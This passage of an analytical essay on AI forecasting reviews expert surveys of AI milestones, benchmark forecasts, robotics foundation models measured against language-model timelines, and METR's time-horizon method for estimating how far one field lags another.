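However, Levermore shuffled the dates only once and got an unlucky result. The probabilities and verdicts in his table imply an average score of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles. A more demanding comparison is a forecaster who gives every milestone the same probability. Levermore estimated that the experts expected about nine of the 32 milestones, or 28%, to happen in time. Giving each milestone that probability would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the experts' separate forecasts. His method handicaps the experts by rounding most of their probabilities down to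 the nearest one they had stated. Still, most of their good score came from expecting roughly the right number of milestones rather than from picking the right ones.

### How later surveys moved the dates

Zhang and colleagues asked about 18 of the milestones again in late 2019, with some rewording, and used 296 responses. They asked when each would be "achieved and made public", which should be no earlier than when it becomes feasible. Even so, 13 of the 18 forecasts moved earlier. The forecast for a computer-written New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the one for the Putnam moved 29 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent progress in language processing, such as BERT, may explain the earlier bestseller date.

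The new forecasts were not always better. Respondents expected the Atari milestone in 2024, but DeepMind announced Agent57 five to six months after they answered.

AI Impacts then ran larger surveys in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778. ChatGPT was released between the two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) compares their results. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that both surveys covered and later for the other 11, and the average forecast moved one year earlier.

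Compared with 2016, though, the predicted dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later and three had moved earlier. Part of this shift comes from the survey method rather than from greater pessimism. The forecast curves start at the date of the survey, so the median can never fall in the past. The surveys kept every old task, including ones that AI had arguably already done. The 2016 dates for poker, laundry, StarCraft and the video game Angry Birds had all passed by the summer of 2022, so those four had to move later whatever respondents believed. Respondents did change their minds about the Putnam contest, moving its date from 2050 to no later than the mid-2030s, which was still too late.

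### Milestones and human-level AI

Each respondent forecast three milestones and also gave dates or probabilities for human-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can together do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Zhang and colleagues could therefore check whether the two sets of forecasts were related. If respondents believed that progress in one field predicts progress in others, those who expected the milestones soon should also have expected human-level machine intelligence soon.

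Zhang and colleagues tested whether a person's date for human-level AI predicted their milestone dates, using the logarithms of both and allowing for some milestones being harder than others. They found no significant link. The p-values in two versions of the test were 0.695 and 0.785, which means that if there were no link, chance alone would produce a stronger apparent link most of the time.

This suggests that respondents had no strong shared view of the milestones as steps towards human-level AI. It also means that people who gave early dates for the milestones may not be optimists about AI in general. Someone who thought cheaper computing was driving progress in every field should have given early dates on both questions or late dates on both. Either few respondents reasoned like this or their answers were too noisy to show it.

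The answers were noisy. In 2023, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years when asked for a year, and within 34 years when asked for a probability. They also dated the automation of all tasks to 2047 but the automation of all occupations to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Because rewording a question can move a forecast by decades, a sample of about 300 people could easily fail to show a real link between two beliefs.

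The test also can't show that the fields themselves advance independently, because it compares people's beliefs. A common cause could drive progress in every field even if no respondent had thought about it. The test doesn't show that researchers ignore news from other fields, either. Someone who is optimistic about poker and pessimistic about human-level AI could still predict earlier dates for both after a breakthrough.

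Many respondents to the later surveys seem to have treated a year of striking progress, mostly in language, as evidence about AI as a whole. Between 2022 and 2023, the median forecast date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while forecasts for individual tasks moved by an average of one year.

### Specialists on their own subfields

Robin Hanson, an economist who did AI research from 1985 to 1993, asked specialists how far their subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. He collected the answers in *AI Progress Estimate* from 2012 to 2017.

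Thore Husfeldt gave the lowest estimate, under 0.5%, for explanations that people can understand. Wendy Hall gave under 1% for computer-assisted training, and Aaron Dollar gave under 1% for robotic grasping. Most of the others said about 5% to 10%, but Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing. Boi Faltings said that his subfield, constraint satisfaction, had already passed human level twenty years earlier. In constraint satisfaction, a program looks for a solution that meets a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable.

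Hanson suspected that 5–10% was typical, which at a steady pace would leave at least a century to go. If a field covers a fraction $p$ of the distance in twenty years, the rest should take

$$20 \times \frac{1-p}{p} \text{ years}.$$

At the rate implied by Cardie's answer of 20%, language processing would need another 80 years from 2013, and a field at 5% would need 380. Ten years after Cardie's answer, GPT-4 could write a good school essay, so the extrapolation failed badly even for the fastest of the unfinished fields.

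The answers worked better as a ranking. They correctly put language well ahead of robotic grasping. But Husfeldt's subfield had the lowest figure in 2017, and by February 2023 Levermore judged that AI could clearly explain its moves in a game to a layperson.

A larger problem is that nobody defined what counts as 1% of the way. Francesca Rossi gave 10% for constraint reasoning, while Faltings and Henry Kautz thought nearly the same field was already beyond human level. If specialists disagree this much about one field, differences between fields may only reflect whom Hanson asked. He names fourteen people, many of whom he met at conferences or private events. One, Timothy Meese, studies human vision, and another, Margaret Boden, answered for no particular subfield.

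Hanson also saw that a specialist looking back may define a field by what it turned out to be good at, so he asked people to judge the field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier.

In the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked a much larger sample a similar question, which was what fraction of the distance to human level their area had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with Hanson's estimate of a century or more. The estimate depends on when respondents started working in their area, and one likely reason for the shorter figure is that many had short careers that fell entirely within the deep learning period.

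### Four benchmarks

Benchmarks have a defined scale, so they avoid some of these problems. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned the forecasting platform Hypermind to predict scores on four benchmarks. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the predictions for 30 June 2022 with the best published results as of that day. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

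| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematics contest problems | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many specialist subjects | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognising pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Video recognition did slightly better than they predicted, and robust image recognition did worse. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach 52% only in 2025, but systems almost reached that score in the first year. By early 2025 the best models scored over 97% on a set of 500 problems from the benchmark.

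The two benchmarks where progress was faster than forecast both consist of written questions, and large language models set the records on both. The other two consist of images or video. This pattern is consistent with a common cause that affected some fields strongly and others weakly. Someone who noticed in 2022 that language models were improving faster than expected would have been right to raise their forecast for another written test, but wrong to raise their forecast for robust image recognition.

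Four benchmarks are a small sample, and the comparison for MATH depended heavily on timing. Google happened to release Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts were due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecasters would have been too optimistic about MATH instead of far too pessimistic. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a forecast could be, which made surprises look larger.

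Steinhardt checked MATH and MMLU again a year later, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH record had reached 69.6%, within the range Hypermind's forecasters now gave, but GPT-4 scored far above their forecast for MMLU. Their forecasts for both benchmarks had been too low the year before, and only the MATH forecast had improved.

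## From language models to robots

Forecasters have twice tried to predict progress in robotics from progress in another field. Between 2012 and 2016, they reasoned that machines that could see would soon handle objects well. Since 2023, they have reasoned from language models, often by deciding which past language model today's robots resemble and assuming robots will advance from there on the same schedule. Language models have proved useful in robots, but the predicted dates depend mostly on which model the forecaster picks.

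### Better eyes

In early 2015 a contributor to an online forum opened a thread called *Discussion of concrete near-to-middle term trends in AI* with predictions for the next five to ten years. The contributor expected computer vision to become the foundation for robotics, because good vision software would do much of the work of interpreting sensor data, and therefore expected rapid progress in industrial and consumer robots.

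Another participant correctly predicted that there would be no robot butlers or maids within ten years, and that robots would work well only where people could control the task and the surroundings. The same person also expected no big commercial successes from advances in vision research, which was less accurate, since phones that unlock by recognising a face depend on those advances. A third participant looked at robot vacuum cleaners and found they had barely changed in a decade. Used as a baseline, that slow progress gave a better forecast for household robots than the argument from vision.

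In April 2016, the technology journalist Jack Clark argued in *Why AI development is going to get even faster. (Yes, really!)* that neural networks were already speeding up robotics. He noted that robots' vision was improving and that Google had just taught robot arms to pick up objects of many shapes and sizes. Clark was right that deep learning would spread through robotics, but he gave no date.

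The Google project also showed why progress might be slow. Up to 14 robot arms made about 800,000 grasp attempts over two months to learn a single skill. Vision researchers had collected their photographs from the internet, but real robots had to make every one of those attempts.

Advances in computer vision improved robots, but only in part. In a 2025 newsletter essay, Paritosh Mohan describes the typical robot of 2015 to 2022 as using neural networks to recognise objects and hand-written rules to plan its movements. Self-driving cars had the same division, and image recognition also helped them least with deciding what to do next.

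### How a robot reuses a language model

A vision-language model takes pictures and text and produces text. It converts small squares of the picture into lists of numbers, which its language model processes together with the lists for words. To make a vision-language-action model, or VLA, developers train it further on recordings of robots at work. Each recording contains camera images, an instruction such as "close the microwave", and the robot's movements. The model learns to produce the movements from the images and the instruction.

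Google DeepMind released the first VLA, RT-2, in July 2023, according to SEP's *Robot Foundation Models Are Not What I Was Expecting*, a post on a software company's blog. As *VLM4VLA* (2026) explains, RT-2 turns movements into the same kind of tokens that a language model uses for words. It divides the range of each movement into 256 steps. Suppose the gripper can move up to 10 centimetres left or right. A move of 2 centimetres to the right becomes step number

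$$\frac{2 + 10}{20} \times 255 = 153.$$

The model produces one such number for each direction of movement and rotation, and another for how far to close the gripper. The robot makes the movement, its camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. *VLA-0* (2025) reports that even an unmodified vision-language model learned to do this by writing the numbers as ordinary text, and beat some specialised methods on benchmark tasks.

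Producing numbers one at a time is slow, and RT-2's largest version managed only one to three actions a second. *π0.7*, published by the company Physical Intelligence in April 2026, describes a faster design. It starts from Gemma 3, a Google vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and adds a smaller network of 860 million parameters, called an action expert. The action expert refines random numbers into a short series of movements in a few rounds, so most of the robots can receive 50 commands a second. During training, the action expert's errors don't change the vision-language model, which keeps that model's training stable.

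This is a clear case of direct import. Each improvement in vision-language models could therefore reach robots fairly soon, provided that the robots are limited by how well they understand pictures and instructions.

### What transfers

DeepMind compared RT-2 with its predecessor RT-1, which had learned from the same robot recordings but was not built on a large vision-language model trained on web data. In about 6,000 trials, the two did similarly well on familiar tasks. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%. Some of this gain may come from size, since RT-2 was also a much larger network. DeepMind noted that the web training helped the robot apply movements it already knew to things it had never handled, but did not teach it any new movements.

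A more controlled comparison supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) finds that robot models lose more than 20% of their performance on every benchmark if they start from scratch instead of from a pretrained vision-language model.

Physical Intelligence also reports some transfer of movements, though between robots. Most of its laundry-folding data came from a light two-armed robot and none came from a larger, heavier industrial one, yet its model π0.7 folded towels and shirts on the larger robot. When ten experienced human operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice, tried folding a shirt with the larger robot for the first time, they got about as far through the task as the model did. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms, whereas operators of the small robot often tilted the gripper.

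Image generation also contributed. In the training data, robots moved food from a fridge to a microwave and never the other way. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, π0.7 needed a second model, adapted from an image generator, to draw what the scene should look like a moment later. The company ran all these tests itself.

The most reliable results published so far come from Generalist AI, which trained its GEN-1 model from scratch instead of starting from a language model. GEN-1 learned from half a million hours of data recorded by devices that people wore while doing manual work, then from about an hour of robot data for each task. In the company's tests, it succeeded 99% of the time at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuums. Its predecessor GEN-0 averaged 64% on these tasks, and the same kind of network without pretraining averaged 19%. GEN-1 also used better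 training methods, so more data explains only part of the gain over GEN-0. Generalist took the practice of pretraining a very large network from language research, but a new language model would not directly improve its robots.

### A scaling law for robots

In November 2025 the company published an estimate of how much more data helps. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes pretraining models on different fractions of 270,000 hours of recordings and then fine-tuning them on 16 sets of tasks. The error in predicting the next movement fell with the amount of pretraining data $D$ as

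$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each set of tasks. In blind comparisons on real robots, more pretraining also raised success rates.

Robot models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving however much data they received, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. Researchers had seen language models stall in the same way, but at around 10 million parameters.

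A developer can use the formula to work out how much data to buy, but predicting a date also requires knowing the exponent, the supply of data, and how prediction error relates to useful work. Halving the error takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as much data, which is about 10 times if the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.3 and 1,024 times if it is 0.1 (both values are only illustrations). Generalist was adding 10,000 hours of data a week in late 2025, which accounts for nearly all the growth to half a million hours by April 2026. At that pace, the next doubling would take about a year and the one after it two years. The formula doesn't cover the relationship between prediction error and useful work. It also has no floor on the error, unlike the formula that Waymo's researchers fitted to their driving models, so it may overstate the gains from very large amounts of data.

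### Tests by outsiders

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest independent test so far. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, operators made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks and factories. For each comparison, an operator made up a task from whatever was at hand and ran two models on it in turn, without knowing which was which. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) used a similar method for a little over 600 comparisons at seven universities and found that this method ranked models more accurately than a fixed set of tests in one place.

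None of the eight systems succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six task categories, such as stacking objects or opening and closing things. The success rate was 30.7% on the tasks that operators rated easiest and 0.4% on the hardest. Operators chose the tasks, so these rates don't measure how well a robot would do a particular job.

Five of the systems were VLAs trained for the robots they controlled. The other three were the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In 901 direct comparisons, a general-purpose model got further with the task 394 times, a VLA got further 265 times, and they tied 242 times. Claude and GPT-6 Astra averaged 11 to 12 percentage points more progress than the VLAs, and Grok averaged 7.5 points less. Both groups usually failed, but this is the best evidence yet that progress in language models carries over to robots, because the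 general-purpose models had not been adapted to the tasks.

Robots did much better in a second test, in which Nguyen and colleagues gave each VLA 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded at the test site on the same robot. Physical Intelligence's older π0.5 then succeeded 84% of the time on a single-arm research robot and 93.6% on a two-armed one, but no model completed any of five tasks on a walking humanoid. Model rankings on different robots agreed only weakly, with a score of 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. If a good result on one robot is such a weak guide to results on another, a good result in language must be a poor guide to when robots will work.

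The study did not include π0.7 or any of Generalist's models, which may be better than the models it tested. One of the study's researchers also seems to have helped build MolmoAct2, which did best among the VLAs in the first test.

Speed is a separate problem. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) tested four public models on moving spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. On average, the best model took about seven times as long per item as a person operating the same robot by remote control. The average counts each permanently lost item as 240 seconds, so it reflects failures as well as slow movements. A person using their own hands would presumably be even faster. Arkhangelskiy works for a robotics company, but he published recordings of every trial so others can check them.

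### Where robots are on the language timeline

Many people who write about robots expect them to have a "ChatGPT moment", and several have estimated when it will come by matching current robots to an earlier language model. Most of these writers sell or invest in robotics or AI, so this section treats their posts as records of what people predicted.

SEP compared the robot models of 2025 with the language models of 2018, the year of GPT-1 and BERT. *Foundation Models in AI Robotics* (2025), by the robotics start-up PrismaX, called Nvidia's GR00T N1 the GPT-2 of robotics. Mohan suggested that π0.5 might be at the GPT-3 stage. In April 2026, Bessemer Venture Partners' *Bessemer Predicts* put robotics at "GPT-2.5", although there was no model by that name. A few months later, Radical Ventures, an investor in Generalist, reported that researchers were calling the company's new GEN-1.5 the "GPT-3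 moment for robotics".

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, 4.5 years after GPT-1, 3.8 years after GPT-2 and 2.5 years after GPT-3. The table below adds those intervals to get the implied dates for robots, assuming they progress at the same speed. For "GPT-2.5" it uses the midpoint between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

| Author | Robots matched to | Starting point | Implied ChatGPT moment | Author's own estimate |
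|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | GPT-1 | Mid-2025 | December 2029 | About five years away |
| PrismaX | GPT-2 | June 2025 | March 2029 | December 2026 |
| Mohan | GPT-3 | Mid-2025 | December 2027 | General-purpose robots about ten years away |
| Bessemer Venture Partners | "GPT-2.5" | April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Not "years away" |
| Radical Ventures | GPT-3 | August 2026 | Early 2029 | None |

The first three authors looked at much the same robots in the same year, yet their comparisons lead to dates up to two years apart. A small change in the matching rule can shift a date by about as much. SEP describes RT-2 as the first VLA and GPT-1 and BERT as the first large language models. Matching RT-2 with GPT-1 and BERT, instead of matching 2025 with 2018, would move SEP's implied date from December 2029 to January 2028.

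The speed at which robots move along the GPT timeline is a poor test of the comparison, because it depends on whose placements are used. PrismaX placed robots at GPT-2 in June 2025, and Radical Ventures placed them at GPT-3 about 14 months later, which is close to the 15 months language models took to cover the same distance. By Mohan's and Bessemer's placements, however, robots went backwards, from GPT-3 in 2025 to GPT-2.5 in 2026.

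The sources also define robotics' "ChatGPT moment" differently. For PrismaX, it comes when robots start to solve real-world problems better than people. Bessemer's milestone is a robot doing a complex task in an unfamiliar place with no human involved, while SEP mainly asks when ordinary software developers will be able to work with robot models. Smart Industry's *Robotics isn’t having its ChatGPT moment just yet*, written by another investor, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has declared that the moment is already here.

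The comparison with GPT-3 has the clearest basis because it rests on a specific ability. GPT-3 became famous for picking up a new task from a few examples in its input. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports a similar ability in robots. After one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. With about 50 demonstrations and ten small training updates per task, its average success rate rose to 83%.

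Generalist compares this with GPT-3's averages of about 45% from one example and 65% from many. The percentages aren't comparable, because the tasks are different and GPT-3 reached 65% without further training. GPT-3 also handled a far wider range of tasks than GEN-1.5's ten, which Generalist describes as simple and short. GEN-1.5 may well have acquired GPT-3's most distinctive ability and still not be 2.5 years from a robot that the public can use.

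### The 18-month forecast

Of these forecasts, only PrismaX's comes due in 2026. On 12 June 2025, PrismaX wrote that robotics was one generation and "perhaps 18 months" away from its ChatGPT moment, which would put that moment around 12 December 2026.

The forecast looks wrong. In the autumn of 2026, the robots in RoboColosseum failed at most everyday tasks, and one of the models tested was GR00T N1.7, a successor to the model that had inspired the forecast. On a generous reading, Generalist's box folding counts in the forecast's favor, but that skill is narrow and needed its own training data. Scored as wrong, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 if "perhaps" means a probability of 50%, and 0.49 if it means 70%.

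Taken literally, the comparison with GPT-2 implied a date of March 2029, more than two years later than PrismaX's own forecast, so it doesn't explain why that forecast was so early. The company seems to have used the history of language models to argue that a breakthrough was coming, then chosen a much shorter interval than that history supports. Even the literal calculation relies on a single past case.

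### Data

Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This is now called Moravec's paradox. A plausible explanation is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine perception and movement but very little time to refine abstract reasoning, so the skills that feel effortless may be the most complex. Generalist cites the paradox to explain why its models needed to be about a hundred times larger than language models before they stopped stalling.

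The paradox has predicted the order of progress fairly well. By 2026, machines were winning mathematics contests while robots still struggled with laundry, though surveyed researchers had expected laundry to come much earlier. The paradox was less accurate about perception, since image recognition reached human scores years before programs could write a good essay. It also gives no estimate of how long dexterity should take.

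The shortage of data is easier to measure. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Generalist's half a million hours of recordings come to 57 years. If the company added 10,000 hours a week, it would take about 1,700 years to reach Goldberg's figure, or about 11 if its total doubled every year. The comparison is rough because an hour of video and movement contains far more raw information than an hour of reading, and nobody knows how much of it a robot needs.

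Bessemer estimates that the world has only about 300,000 hours of robot manipulation data. Generalist alone claims to have more than that, probably because it records people rather than robots. Generalist says robotics is "no longer limited by data", but several executives Bessemer interviewed still treat data as a central problem.

Developers have three main ways to get more data without paying people to operate robots by remote control:

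- Simulation is cheap and works well for walking. It works less well for handling things, because simulators are still poor at reproducing how cloth slides or how a soft object gives way. GEN-1.5 offers a partial way round this. A single simulated demonstration was enough to show it some tasks, although its training included no simulated data.
- Video of people is plentiful, with about a billion hours on the internet by Bessemer's count. Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of it, then added 62 hours of robot data. The model picked up and placed objects successfully 80% of the time without practising the particular task. Video doesn't record how hard a hand is pressing, however, and the investor writing in Smart Industry concedes that turning predictions about video into movements in real time is still an unsolved problem.
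- Fleet data comes from robots that are already at work. This is Goldberg's preferred answer. He wants engineers to use conventional methods to make robots good enough to sell, then let the robots collect data on the job, as Waymo's cars do. Physical Intelligence found that recordings of its robots' own attempts, including failures, made π0.7 better and especially faster, as long as labels marked which attempts had gone well. But a company needs useful robots before it can have a large fleet.

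Data from deployed robots could make progress speed up suddenly, because better robots would sell more widely and collect more data. Forecasters who extrapolate from today's slow collection would then be too pessimistic. But this feedback would not start if robots stayed just below the level at which customers buy them. Forecasters can't use the history of language models to predict which will happen, because text was already abundant.

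### Touch, hardware and reliability

More video may not help robots with tasks that depend on touch. Rodney Brooks argued in September 2025 that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity from watching people. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and he cites an experiment in which a woman took about four times as long to light a match when her fingertips were numbed. He points out that speech and image recognition benefited from decades of work on capturing sound and pictures, and that there has been no comparable work on touch. In January 2026 he predicted that robots in use would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

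The box-folding results suggest that robots can do more with simple grippers than one might expect from Brooks's argument. But they are only weak evidence against it, because a company can choose tasks that suit its grippers, and Generalist says that not every task it tried reached 99%.

Robots have hardware delays that chatbots didn't. ChatGPT could spread within days because its users already owned computers. Someone has to build and maintain every robot, and Mohan reports that batteries last only two to four hours. Some robot prices are falling quickly, though. The head of a drone company told Bessemer that the price of ground robots for construction sites had fallen from $100,000 to under $15,000 within a few years.

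Reliability may be the hardest requirement to meet. A chatbot's user can ignore a bad answer, but a robot's mistake can break something. If a household chore takes 20 steps and a robot completes each with 99% probability, it will finish the chore without an error $0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$ of the time. At 90% per step, that falls to 12%. A robot that folds a box every 12 seconds, about GEN-1's speed, would spoil three boxes an hour if it folded 99% of them correctly.

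Generalist also reports that GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. If the company didn't select its best run, that implies a failure rate below about 0.2%, so high reliability is possible on a simple, repetitive task. Bessemer expects general deployment to require 99.9% reliability and thinks getting there from 80% will need new approaches, such as touch sensors. Lisa Yan, a founder who used to work at Waymo, told the firm that even going from 99% to 99.9% takes longer than most people realise.

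### Robots at work in 2026

Most working robots owe little to language models. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories at the end of 2024, and the great majority repeat movements that engineers have programmed. According to Bessemer Venture Partners, the newer robots that earn money are also built for narrow tasks, such as moving goods in warehouses, assisting surgeons, delivering parcels and inspecting industrial sites.

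General-purpose robot models are at an earlier stage. Generalist opened GEN-1 to selected partners in April 2026, and SEP lists companies that are building home and kitchen robots around similar models. Bessemer expects developers to wait until at least 2028 for a robot model that is as easy to use as today's language models. Until then, it expects most of the money to go to companies that collect their own data for one kind of work and adapt their robots to that work.

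## Whether growth rates match across benchmarks

Placing robots at the GPT-2 or GPT-3 stage helps predict when they will reach later stages only if they improve as fast as language models did. The most direct check of that kind of assumption comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. In July 2025 its researcher Thomas Kwa compared nine benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* and found that models had reached very different levels in different fields but were improving at similar speeds in most of them. If that is right, a forecaster can use the gap in ability between two fields to estimate how many years one is behind the other.

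### One unit for different tests

A score of 70% in mathematics and one of 40% in computer use aren't comparable, because one test may simply have easier questions. METR's unit is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR had people and AI models attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve relating each model's success to task length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve as

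$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the length of the task and $h$ is the model's horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, a model completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, gives about the same figures for the best model of early 2025.

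Some of the other benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing. If $c$ is the score from guessing alone, the curve becomes

$$p = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Suppose a model gets 40% on questions with four options, each of which takes an expert 30 minutes. Guessing would give 25%, so the model really solves $(0.40 - 0.25)/0.75 = 20\%$ of them. With a slope of 1, its horizon is 7.5 minutes, compared with 20 minutes without the correction.

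Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope. In those cases Kwa assumed a slope and solved for the horizon. The assumption has little effect when the score is near 50%, but a large effect when the score is far from 50%. If a model completes 80% of a set of two-minute tasks, its horizon is 8 minutes with a slope of 1 and 32 minutes with a slope of 0.5. The assumed slope also affects the growth rate, since halving the slope halves the doubling time.

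METR later found some support for using a single slope for all models, which predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a separate slope for each model did. But those were METR's own tasks, so the result doesn't show that a science exam and a computer-use test have the same slope.

### Levels and growth rates in 2025

In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every 2 to 6 months. In computer use, where a model operates a desktop or a website through the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, around two minutes, but grew at a similar rate. Tesla's driving system was the clear exception. Its horizon, based on how long the car drove before a person had to take over, doubled about every 20 months.

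Kwa warned that the figures for any one benchmark were noisy. Time horizon is also a poor measure in some fields. A question about an hour of video may depend on a single scene, so a longer video doesn't necessarily make a harder question. Ho mentions Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that chess programs of the early 1990s would already have had horizons of hours or days. That didn't mean computers could do a day's office work.

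The chess example is a stronger objection to applying one field's level to another than to applying its growth rate, which is what a lag calculation requires. Two months before publishing the comparison, Kwa wrote in a comment on Ho's essay that growth rates also varied significantly between fields. He still predicted that benchmarks closer to real economic work would be "a constant factor harder but improve at similar rates". Another commenter expected such benchmarks to improve more slowly.

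### Turning a gap into a lag

If two fields grow at the same rate and one is ahead by a factor of $G$, the lag is the number of doublings in $G$ multiplied by the doubling time $d$:

$$\text{lag} = d \times \log_2 G.$$

A gap of 50 times is about 5.6 doublings, because $2^{5.6}$ is about 50. At four months per doubling, that makes about 23 months, so computer use should reach the software level of July 2025 in about June 2027. The ranges in Kwa's results allow anything from 11 months, with a gap of 40 times and a two-month doubling time, to 40 months, with a gap of 100 times and a six-month doubling time.

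The formula fails when growth rates differ. Let the doubling time be $d_s$ in the source field and $d_t$ in the target field, and let $L_0$ be the lag at some starting level. At a level $n$ doublings higher, the lag is

$$L(n) = L_0 + n\,(d_t - d_s).$$

Suppose software and driving both reached a horizon of one minute on the same day, and the horizon then doubled every 4 months in software and every 20 months in driving. Driving would reach two minutes 16 months after software did, but it would reach 64 minutes eight years after. Because the lag grows, a forecaster who assumed it would stay at 16 months would predict driving's later milestones increasingly too early. If the field being forecast starts behind but grows faster, the lag shrinks and that field eventually takes the lead.

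Small differences in growth rate matter less over a short period. If computer use doubled every five months while software doubled every four, computer use would take 28 months instead of 23 to grow 50-fold and reach software's current level. But such differences are hard to measure. In January 2026 METR published new estimates after expanding its own tests from 170 to 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the field and most of the models were the same. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

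The choice of period matters even more. The table converts a 50-fold gap using METR's revised doubling times for software.

| Period for the trend | Doubling time (days) | Lag for a 50-fold gap (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 36 |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 24 |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 17 |

### Computer use in 2026

The comparison implied a forecast for computer use that can be partly checked. If the horizon started at two minutes in July 2025 and doubled every four months, it would have reached about 13 minutes by June 2026. Doubling every six months would have brought it to about 7 minutes, and doubling every two months to about 90.

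OSWorld is a set of desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes each. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a much harder set of 108 tasks, with a median length of 1.6 hours. In one, a model has to file a travel claim by collecting receipts from email and a bank's website, and a message that arrives partway through changes the claim. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the old benchmark, but only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

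Treating every task as having the median length of its benchmark, these two scores are enough to solve for both unknowns in METR's curve. Since $p/(1-p) = (h/t)^{\beta}$,

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(0.835/0.165) - \ln(0.206/0.794)}{\ln 48} \approx 0.77, \qquad h = 2 \times \left(\frac{0.835}{0.165}\right)^{1/0.77} \approx 17 \text{ minutes},$$

where 48 is the ratio of the two task lengths. That is close to the 13 minutes the forecast implied.

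The lag between software and computer use is also close to the 23 months calculated from the gap. By METR's revised estimates, GPT-4o had a software horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 60 minutes in February 2025. If the horizon grew smoothly between those dates, it reached 17 minutes in about late September 2024. Computer use therefore reached that level roughly 21 months after software did.

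This agreement is closer than the method gives reason to expect, because the two benchmarks differ in much more than length. In Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes, and there are about 27 per task. A good part of the new tasks' difficulty also comes from things other than length. The curve fitted to Opus 4.8 gives it a 39% chance of completing a 30-minute task, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8's predecessor, Opus 4.7, completed only 20–24% of the tasks under 45 minutes and none of those over 163 minutes. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, models could generally operate the programs but forgot constraints, missed new information and guessed when they should have asked the user.

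To be useful, the forecast also has to be more accurate than one based on OSWorld's own history. When its developers released the benchmark in April 2024, the best system completed 12.2% of the tasks. By May 2025, according to Ho, the best score was 42.5%. Assuming the same slope of 0.77, these scores imply a doubling time of about four months, the same as the one taken from software. In this case, then, the comparison with software added nothing. It would be more useful for a new benchmark with no history.

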